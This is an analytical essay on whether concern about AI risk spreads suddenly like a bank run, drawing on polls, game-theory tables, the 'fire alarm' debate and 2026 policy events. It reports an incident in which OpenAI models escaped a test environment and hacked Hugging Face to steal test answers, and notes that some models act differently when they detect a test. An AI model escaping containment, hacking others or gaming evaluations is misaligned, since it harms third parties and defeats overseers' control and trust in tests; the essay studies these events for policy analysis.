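In the game, people gain from the fall only if they helped cause it. That fits a depositor, who withdraws to save her own money. But safer AI would benefit people who kept quiet just as much as those who spoke, so each person could leave the speaking to others. The comparison works only if speaking brings a personal reward, such as a reputation for having been right or, as in Kuran's account of revolutions, relief from pretending.

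Some people in the industry do seem to find it risky to speak out. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures on a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, lists 867 names and 267 anonymous signatories. Some of the 267 may simply value their privacy. An anonymous signature still adds to the count, with less risk to the signer.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

The best-known argument about silence on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at nearly every intellectual task.

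Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so they see only other people looking calm.

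He argues that smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false. People leave when the alarm rings because it creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. When they see only smoke, they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they think it is because they doubt there is a fire.

If he is right, concern about AI could spread in something like a run, because many people who appear calm have private doubts. But Yudkowsky thinks nothing will trigger one, because people will be able to dispute every sign that AGI is near. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that computers were improving and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts are no better placed to give warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years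 away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of prominent AI researchers who had been agreeing that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 44 years, but expected the same for every occupation in 121 years.

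The essay therefore gives reason to expect a long silence, but no reason to expect sudden recognition after it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted his warning that people who wait for an alarm will, in the average case, not act until "after it's essentially over".

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms seldom work like this even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She suspects alarms mostly help by waking people, by making an unbearable noise, or because a school or employer has ordered everyone to leave.

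In Grace's experience, people who notice smoke talk each other into acting. One asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks so too, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. Grace also cites the ozone layer, where the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, probably prompted by people who were already worried. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew, although others opposed them to the end.

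People did come to take these dangers seriously, so these cases cannot show how often such talk finishes too late. A reader commenting on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* makes a related objection. The reader says that alarms may well be rare, and that this is bad because it means nobody has built a way to create common knowledge.

Grace stresses that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do. She suggests that a public warning from Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than a computer's victory at the board game Go is, because a person has taken responsibility for judging the danger.

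Events since 2017 support Grace on one point. Yudkowsky wrote that people would never, before the end, be able to see from those around them that they could call AGI imminent without seeming stupid or frightened. But 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Unless the end is very close, the fear of seeming stupid or frightened has faded sooner than he expected.

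### Names on a list

Two campaigns have tried to create common knowledge directly. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, lasting at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

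According to their websites, both campaigns want it to become common knowledge that more and more experts and well-known people share the concern. The 2023 site adds that people can find it hard to voice such worries.

A public list of signatories can show a worried researcher which of her colleagues would back her up, whereas an opinion survey might show only that half of all researchers are worried. Each signatory tells colleagues that she is worried and knows that the other signatories have done the same. People who sign later can also point to those who signed first. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the early signatories of the 2025 statement included both Steve Bannon, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their names make it harder to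 dismiss the worry as belonging to one party. The statement later collected more than 71,000 signatures.

But people can know that everyone is worried without expecting anyone to act. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Signing only showed that they were worried, whereas a depositor's withdrawal both shows her worry and weakens the bank.

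Some writers on AI policy use the term "risk awareness moment" for the further stage at which concern about extreme risks makes drastic measures possible, though not certain. Who has to be concerned depends on the measure. An agreement between companies might require only their leaders to be concerned, while a national law requires concern among legislators and perhaps voters too.

Such a moment can arrive suddenly even if concern grows steadily. Suppose 41 per cent of legislators favour strict rules and the figure rises by 2 points a year. A bill would fail in each of the next four years and pass in the fifth. Newspapers would report a dramatic change, although polls would have shown a steady rise in support. The moment may also never come, because AI capabilities could grow so fast that most people would have no time to change their minds.

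### Growing used to the smoke

Many people who work on AI risk expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could, but might not, prompt action against a larger danger. The essayist Gwern complains that in practice people call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them, which makes the claim that a warning shot would convince them true by definition.

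Governments may not need a disaster to prompt them to act on AI. The number of people concerned about AI has grown over the past fifteen years or so, and has grown faster since the start of 2026. Job losses could create pressure for action without any accident. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before dealing with earlier dangers, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. An AI catastrophe might kill them too, and it might come without a smaller one first. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, which suggests they can take an argument seriously without a demonstration.

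Governments that grasped the nuclear danger early responded by building the weapon, which makes the example less encouraging than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union later both said they wanted complete disarmament but never agreed on the details. A record of rising concern also cannot show that concern will rise far enough in time.

Small steps can also dull people's concern. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, an event would change policy only if, among other conditions, it came early enough, happened suddenly, surprised people, looked like the work of AI and turned people against further AI development. Many alarming developments happen too gradually to meet these conditions. Ukrainian forces have taken Russian soldiers prisoner using only robots, and in April 2026 they captured a position with only unmanned machines. The press covered such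 assaults as defence-industry news.

The damage an event does is a poor guide to the impression it makes. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The pipeline wasn't damaged, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. Even a disaster that everyone notices may change little. The essay points out that Covid-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

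Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe another way people stop listening. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when it is still too early. Others rightly dismiss it, and by the time the technology justifies the alarm, they are used to dismissing it.

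This resembles the regime change game after a failed attack, when people trust the status quo because it has survived. In the basic version of that game the trust is reasonable, because the status quo is as strong as it was before. AI systems change from year to year, so a false alarm about an old system is weak evidence about a new one.

Habituation is therefore a reason to doubt that recognition would be sudden, but not a reason to expect it to be gradual, since people who have grown used to each small step may never recognise the danger at all. Habituation is also incomplete. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". But OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies made news around the world.

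### Recognition does not cause the danger

Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. AI systems would not become harder to control if everyone came to expect loss of control. But the belief that the no-action position is about to lose support can be self-fulfilling, because people who hold that belief are more willing to speak against the position.

This changes the harm a mistake can do. A false rumour about a bank can ruin people whether or not they believe it. A false alarm about AI might delay useful products, waste public money and make people slower to believe the next warning, but it would not cause the catastrophe people feared.

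An insolvent bank that keeps losing money will eventually run out of cash, so its depositors are bound to find out. Nothing comparable forces people to notice AI loss of control before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent a catastrophe. People could therefore recognise loss of control too late, whereas depositors who run on a sound bank act too early.

### Slowing down first

A company that slows AI development first may lose its customers to a rival, whereas the first depositor to leave a bank gets all her money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat.

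Two invented examples show why the details matter. In each, two companies choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are one company's gains, and the other company faces the same numbers.

Slowing pays if the other company slows:

| | Other company slows | Other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing always pays:

| | Other company slows | Other company races |
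|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

The tables differ in one number, the reward for racing while the other company slows. When that reward is 3, there are two equilibria, as at the bank. Either both companies slow or both race. If a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will slow, slowing is worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so it races. At 80 per cent, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it slows. A company does better by slowing when it puts the chance above two-thirds. A public event that made each company more confident that the other would slow could therefore move both from racing to slowing, even if nothing else had changed.

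When the reward is 5, the same event does not stop the companies from racing. If each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to slow, slowing is still worth 3.2, but racing is worth 4.4. A company would race even if it were certain the other would slow, so both would end up with 2 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a change in what the companies expect of each other cannot solve it.

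A change in what the companies believe about the danger might turn the race into a coordination problem, because it alters the numbers. Suppose both companies decide that if either of them races, there is a one in ten chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 20. That lowers every number in the second table by 2, except the 4 for slowing together. Racing while the other company slows is now worth 3, so slowing pays if the other slows, and the switch again comes at two-thirds. If the companies put the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, racing pays whatever the other does, as before. Recognition would therefore have this effect only if companies expected to suffer enough from the catastrophe themselves, and they would still have to solve the coordination problem.

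It is hard to tell which table is closer to the truth, because they differ only in whether a company would keep racing if it knew that its rivals had slowed, and no leading AI company has yet faced that choice. Axios uses the name of the second table, but slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the July 2026 statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes it as a call for the ability to brake if necessary rather than for a pause now. Their endorsement does not show which table applies, because in both a company gains when the other one slows, whatever it does itself. Each company would therefore praise slowing down in either case, like the two investors who could not trust each other's encouragement.

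In the second table, a fine for racing of between 1 and 2 units would make slowing worthwhile if the other company also slowed, and a larger fine would make it worthwhile whatever the other did. Companies could also make binding promises to each other, but competition law may prevent this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of American antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk grows as companies commit more firmly to pausing together. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with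 a competitor, but pausing alone has the lowest payoff in both tables.

Calls for AI companies to slow down could thus spread like a run even if slowing down itself did not. Thousands of people might make such calls within a few months, and each company might agree but carry on as before.

### No balance sheet

Officials can eventually determine whether a bank was insolvent by examining its assets, as they did at the First National Bank of Clovis. Even at Silicon Valley Bank, whose accounts made it look healthier than it was, outsiders could look up the market prices of the bonds it held. They could also see how close it was to insolvency, because a bank that has lost half its capital is halfway there.

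AI has no such measure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so weaker systems may do nothing clearly alarming. They also expect experts will never agree on what any single observation means, partly because developers have reasons to play down bad news, even to themselves.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale from 0 to 5 as a substitute. At level 1, signs of loss of control appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in products already in use, and by level 4 incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control no longer work. But nobody can work out the level from a set of accounts. The researchers warn that even a single audit may not capture how a system behaves in the real world, since some models act differently when they detect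 a test. They add that the systems may already be in large-scale use by level 4.

Without a common measure, people's private estimates can stay far apart, which makes the change less abrupt in the regime change game. In the earlier illustration, estimates were wrong by at most 2 points, and with the highest penalty for speaking, the first person spoke three months before the no-action position fell. If estimates could be wrong by 20 points, the position would still fall in the thirteenth year, but the first people would speak about two and a half years before it fell. For most of that time, they would look like a small minority that had failed to persuade anyone.

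## Has concern about AI risen steadily or in jumps?

If concern about AI spreads like a bank run, it should stay flat for long periods and then jump suddenly. This is easiest to check for the public, because pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions for years. For AI company staff and lawmakers, the evidence is mainly what they choose to say and do in public. All three groups heard the same news in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Comparing the months before and after that announcement gives a rough test of the theory.

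### The public's jump in 2023

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew, an American polling organisation, has asked adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
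| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in concern came in the eight months after December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before that month's survey began, so many people probably first heard of modern chatbots during those eight months. Concern then barely changed for three years, while AI systems became far more capable. The latest survey covered 3,488 people and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small later changes could be due to chance.

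The jump may exaggerate how much people changed their minds. The share with mixed feelings fell by 10 percentage points, but someone whose feelings were almost balanced needed only a slightly worse impression of AI to change her answer. The flat years could also hide growing concern, because someone who was already more concerned than excited would give the same answer even if she became terrified.

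The question also covers everything AI does in daily life, so people may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than loss of control. The last survey ended on 28 June 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### Worry about human extinction

Concern about extinction specifically, by contrast, seems to have fallen between April 2023 and late 2024. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, 43 per cent were. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used almost the same words and found 36 per cent.

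By September 2026 concern had risen again among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If a quarter of adults are liberals, that rise would add only about 5 points to the national figure, so a national average can hide a large change in one group. Because the two polls are three years apart, they cannot show whether concern among liberals rose gradually or suddenly.

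Some people who tell a pollster they are concerned may think extinction is likely, while others may think it very unlikely but too terrible to ignore. Another survey had separate questions about worry and probability. It estimated that 72 per cent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI, and that only 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years.

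Later polls have higher figures, but their questions were different. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The difference between YouGov's 46 per cent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not by itself show a surge in concern, because a "threat" to survival is milder than the end of the human race, and more people may be willing to say they are concerned about it.

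### Is AI developing too fast?

Four pollsters asked about the pace of AI development in 2026, three before July and one after. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the Fox News figures, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the February ones. YouGov (2026) asked in May. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

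| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| 17–23 February | Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The September figure is in the middle of the earlier ones, so there is no sign that the July incident produced a large jump. Differences between the polls could still hide a modest jump. Pew, for example, let people answer that they were not sure, and 16 per cent did.

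Small changes in wording matter a lot in these polls. Three weeks after its May poll, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and the share saying "too fast" was 6 points lower among Democrats, 10 among independents and 2 among Republicans. Opinion probably did not change that much in three weeks. The gap between YouGov's 71 per cent in May and AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September is within the range of these differences, so it cannot show that concern fell.

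Other worries had been growing before the summer. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, and by 12 points among people under 30. Semafor reports that polling by Bentley University and Gallup found nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Attitudes had improved in the two years before that rise. These changes look gradual, but the surveys were run once a year or less often, so a jump between two of them would look the same as a slow climb.

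YouGov did see a change in September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), its report on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. By then people had heard about both the July incident and a series of warnings from AI company staff in early September, so the poll cannot separate their effects.

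A survey that questions the same people repeatedly could do better, because it would show who had changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania runs such a panel. In February and March, 65 per cent of its 1,330 respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Annenberg's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers a second round of questions. That round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement, so it is a good baseline for any later one.

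### What people think others believe

All these figures measure people's own opinions, but the theory of runs depends on what people think others believe. A pollster could measure that by asking, "What percentage of Americans do you think would say AI is developing too fast?" If the average guess were 35 per cent when the true figure was 64, many people would be underestimating how many others shared their concern, and a well-publicised poll could change their behaviour without changing their view of AI. If the average guess were 65 per cent, there would be no hidden agreement to reveal.

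For the general public, the second case seems more likely. News organisations had been reporting since at least the start of 2026 that majorities were worried about the pace of AI, so this concern was already public. Guesses about what colleagues think matter more inside an AI company or a legislature, where being the only one to speak up is riskier.

Polls like these are also a poor measure of how much people care. Someone who told Pew in February that AI development was too fast would give the same answer as someone who now votes on the issue. The director of political data at *The Argument*, an American magazine, recalled that polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. *The Argument* suggests that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

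### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

The July incident was such a danger becoming real, at least on a small scale. The public learned about it in two stages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, discloses that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
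| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*, with over 1,100 signatures on the first day |
| 3 September | Five state legislators call on AI companies to agree on a joint limit to their pace |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model was behind it and assumed somebody had sent it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the attack as a step from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

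The next day OpenAI (2026) explained that nobody had ordered the attack. Its researchers had been testing how well some of its models could hack in a supposedly closed environment. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

The damage did not change between 16 and 21 July, but in that time people learned that the developer had not intended the attack, and a story about criminals became one about control of AI. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. The incident was a warning shot rather than AI loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop it.

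Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an out-of-control AI system, and would require companies to report such incidents. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

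Given the speed of this response, the incident probably prompted the Kill Switch Act, but another bill introduced on the same day had a longer history. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large AI developers to be independently audited. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it was part of a larger draft that the two had released about seven weeks earlier. The incident may have hurried the bill's introduction, but it was not the reason they wrote it.

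### Did AI company staff change their minds?

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* looks more like a bank run than anything in the polls does. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. By 29 July, more than 1,200 people from rival companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

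The timing of the signatures does not fit a public chain reaction, though. In Granovetter's crowd, each person joins after seeing others join. But over 1,100 of the 1,224 people on a later copy of the list had signed by the end of the first day, so most must have decided before they could read the published list or within hours of its appearing. A chain reaction could still have happened earlier if colleagues told each other privately who was going to sign.

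Publishing all the signatures together also makes concern look more sudden than it may have been, because some signatories may have been worried for years before they were ready to speak. Three company heads had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic had warned in June 2026, before the incident, that the world lacked the tools to slow AI that was speeding up its own development. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories probably felt a general unease with many causes.

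A second burst of warnings came in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes these statements and a similar warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

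The regime change game would predict this if each person who spoke made it safer for the next. Hubinger was explicitly supporting Coxon, so at least one of these statements was a response to another. But the speakers had also all just seen the same technical news. A few days before, OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and announced that it had built an automated research intern. Within the same week, it published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It is therefore hard to tell how far the statements prompted one another and how far they were separate reactions to the news. Historians have a similar difficulty with runs on several banks in one city, which may have spread from bank to bank or had a common cause.

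A repeated survey of these employees would be better evidence, because the signatures and resignations come from people who chose to speak. There is no count of those who read the statement and decided not to sign.

### Lawmakers' attention came and went

Concern about AI surged in Washington in 2023, at about the same time as it jumped among the public. OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models, and governments held a summit on AI safety. Washington's concern then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate advanced AI. Public concern stayed at 50 per cent or more in Pew's surveys throughout this period, so lawmakers were not simply following opinion.

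By December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI legislation (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

Attention returned in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed national security officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing such concerns for months.

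The administration began to intervene in June, when President Trump ordered a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities and invited companies to let the government test new models before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Days later, the government used export controls to restrict Mythos and a related model for two weeks. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who doubted that the July incident would lead to regulation by itself but thought it mattered because it came so soon after Mythos.

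That account resembles the case of a depositor who withdraws her money only after several bad signs. A sixth sign may look decisive, although it carries no more information than the first. Someone who studied only the week after 21 July would credit the incident with a change that several events produced together.

Pressure kept building in September, when five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California said the reports "should serve as a warning shot to us all". In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the companies to negotiate a limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. Their concern was not new, since all five had already sponsored AI safety laws that their states had enacted.

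In Congress, the warnings from company staff had at least as much effect as the incident. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week of those warnings and that older proposals were revived. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to assess AI systems, writing that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do online. On 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations urged the Senate to set binding safety standards, citing both the incidents and the whistleblowers.

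Congress then went into recess. House Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated that the House would not act before its six-week break, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that had passed committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

### What had changed by December

Proposals to regulate AI had become stronger by the end of the year, which suggests that the summer was more than a spike of attention. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

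| Proposal | Main difference | Support |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and regulators can limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican |

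None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws broadly. Hashim and colleagues call this change over six months a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

None of the proposals is law, however. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The FRONTIER Act has lost its leading Republican, at least for now, so stronger wording has not always brought broader support.

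The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Less than three months earlier, the president was calling the danger a hoax. Officials can evidently abandon a hands-off policy in practice while their leader still defends it in public, so his speeches are a poor guide to when the government recognised the danger.

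### Different patterns in different groups

Concern about AI has risen at different times in different groups, and the record does not show everybody crossing one national threshold in July 2026. Public concern about AI in general jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. Worry about extinction rose later, mainly among liberals, but the exact timing is unknown. AI company staff began to speak out in sudden bursts, which is the closest match to bank run theory, although their private opinions may have changed much more slowly. Lawmakers' attention has risen in several steps since April 2026, after rising and falling once before.

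That earlier retreat suggests the latest rise may not be permanent. A closed bank does not recover if its depositors calm down a year later, but a government can lose interest in a danger and drop its plans. By December the present wave had lasted about eight months, less than five of them since the incident, and the wave of 2023 also produced months of serious proposals.

Whether Congress acts also depends on a few people much more than the regime change game assumes. In that game everyone's action counts equally, but a Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor even if most members support it, and most laws need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Control of Congress passes to the Democrats in January 2027. A bill that stood no chance in September could then reach a vote within weeks, which would look like a sudden change of mind even if no member had become more worried about AI.

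## Would a sudden change of mind help or hinder a coordinated response?

Panic closes banks, but in March 1933 it also let the American government shut every bank for a week and pass a major law in a day. Sudden alarm about AI loss of control could likewise help or hinder a coordinated response. It might persuade governments and companies to accept limits together, or it might come too late, lead them to choose the wrong remedy, or set them against each other.

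### What alarm makes possible

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that international talks on AI are stuck. The United States prefers to shield its AI companies from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. According to the paper, a crisis might change these positions, but better summits will not.

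A crisis gives leaders less time to decide and makes it harder for anyone to block a decision. It can also reduce the risk of acting first, because a leader who sees voters in rival countries demanding the same limits has more reason to expect their leaders to follow. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that officials find it easier to respond to a failure that has happened than to a forecast of one.

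A conditional treaty can reduce that risk further. Suppose ten countries would each accept a limit on AI development if at least six others did. None will adopt it alone, however worried it is. But each can safely sign a treaty that takes effect only after seven signatures, because it won't be bound until six others have signed. Alarm still matters, because in calmer times fewer than seven countries might accept the limit even if the others did.

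A sudden rise in support for strict rules may not last long. Suppose 45 per cent of legislators normally support them, an alarming event raises this to 75 per cent, and the extra support halves every six months. Support then stays above 60 per cent for six months. A bill that needs 60 per cent will succeed if it takes five months to write and pass, but a bill that takes nine months will fail unless the event raises support to about 87 per cent.

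Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties before a crisis. They point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it.

Their evidence comes mainly from three crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on rules requiring banks to hold more capital. All the major economies had suffered, experts broadly understood the cause, and central banks already had the staff and powers to act. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the job of making them. Covid-19 killed millions, yet governments blamed each other and did little to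 help them coordinate next time.

We cannot tell from three famous crises how often crises lead to reform. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with each country's long-term average, then looked at whether its policies for reducing disaster risk improved over the next four years. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved their policies no more than the others. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan reported almost none.

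Governments graded their own progress in this study, so the scores may be unreliable. A serious AI accident might also be more surprising than floods and storms, which are familiar. But the results suggest that harm alone is not enough to cause reform.

### Chernobyl

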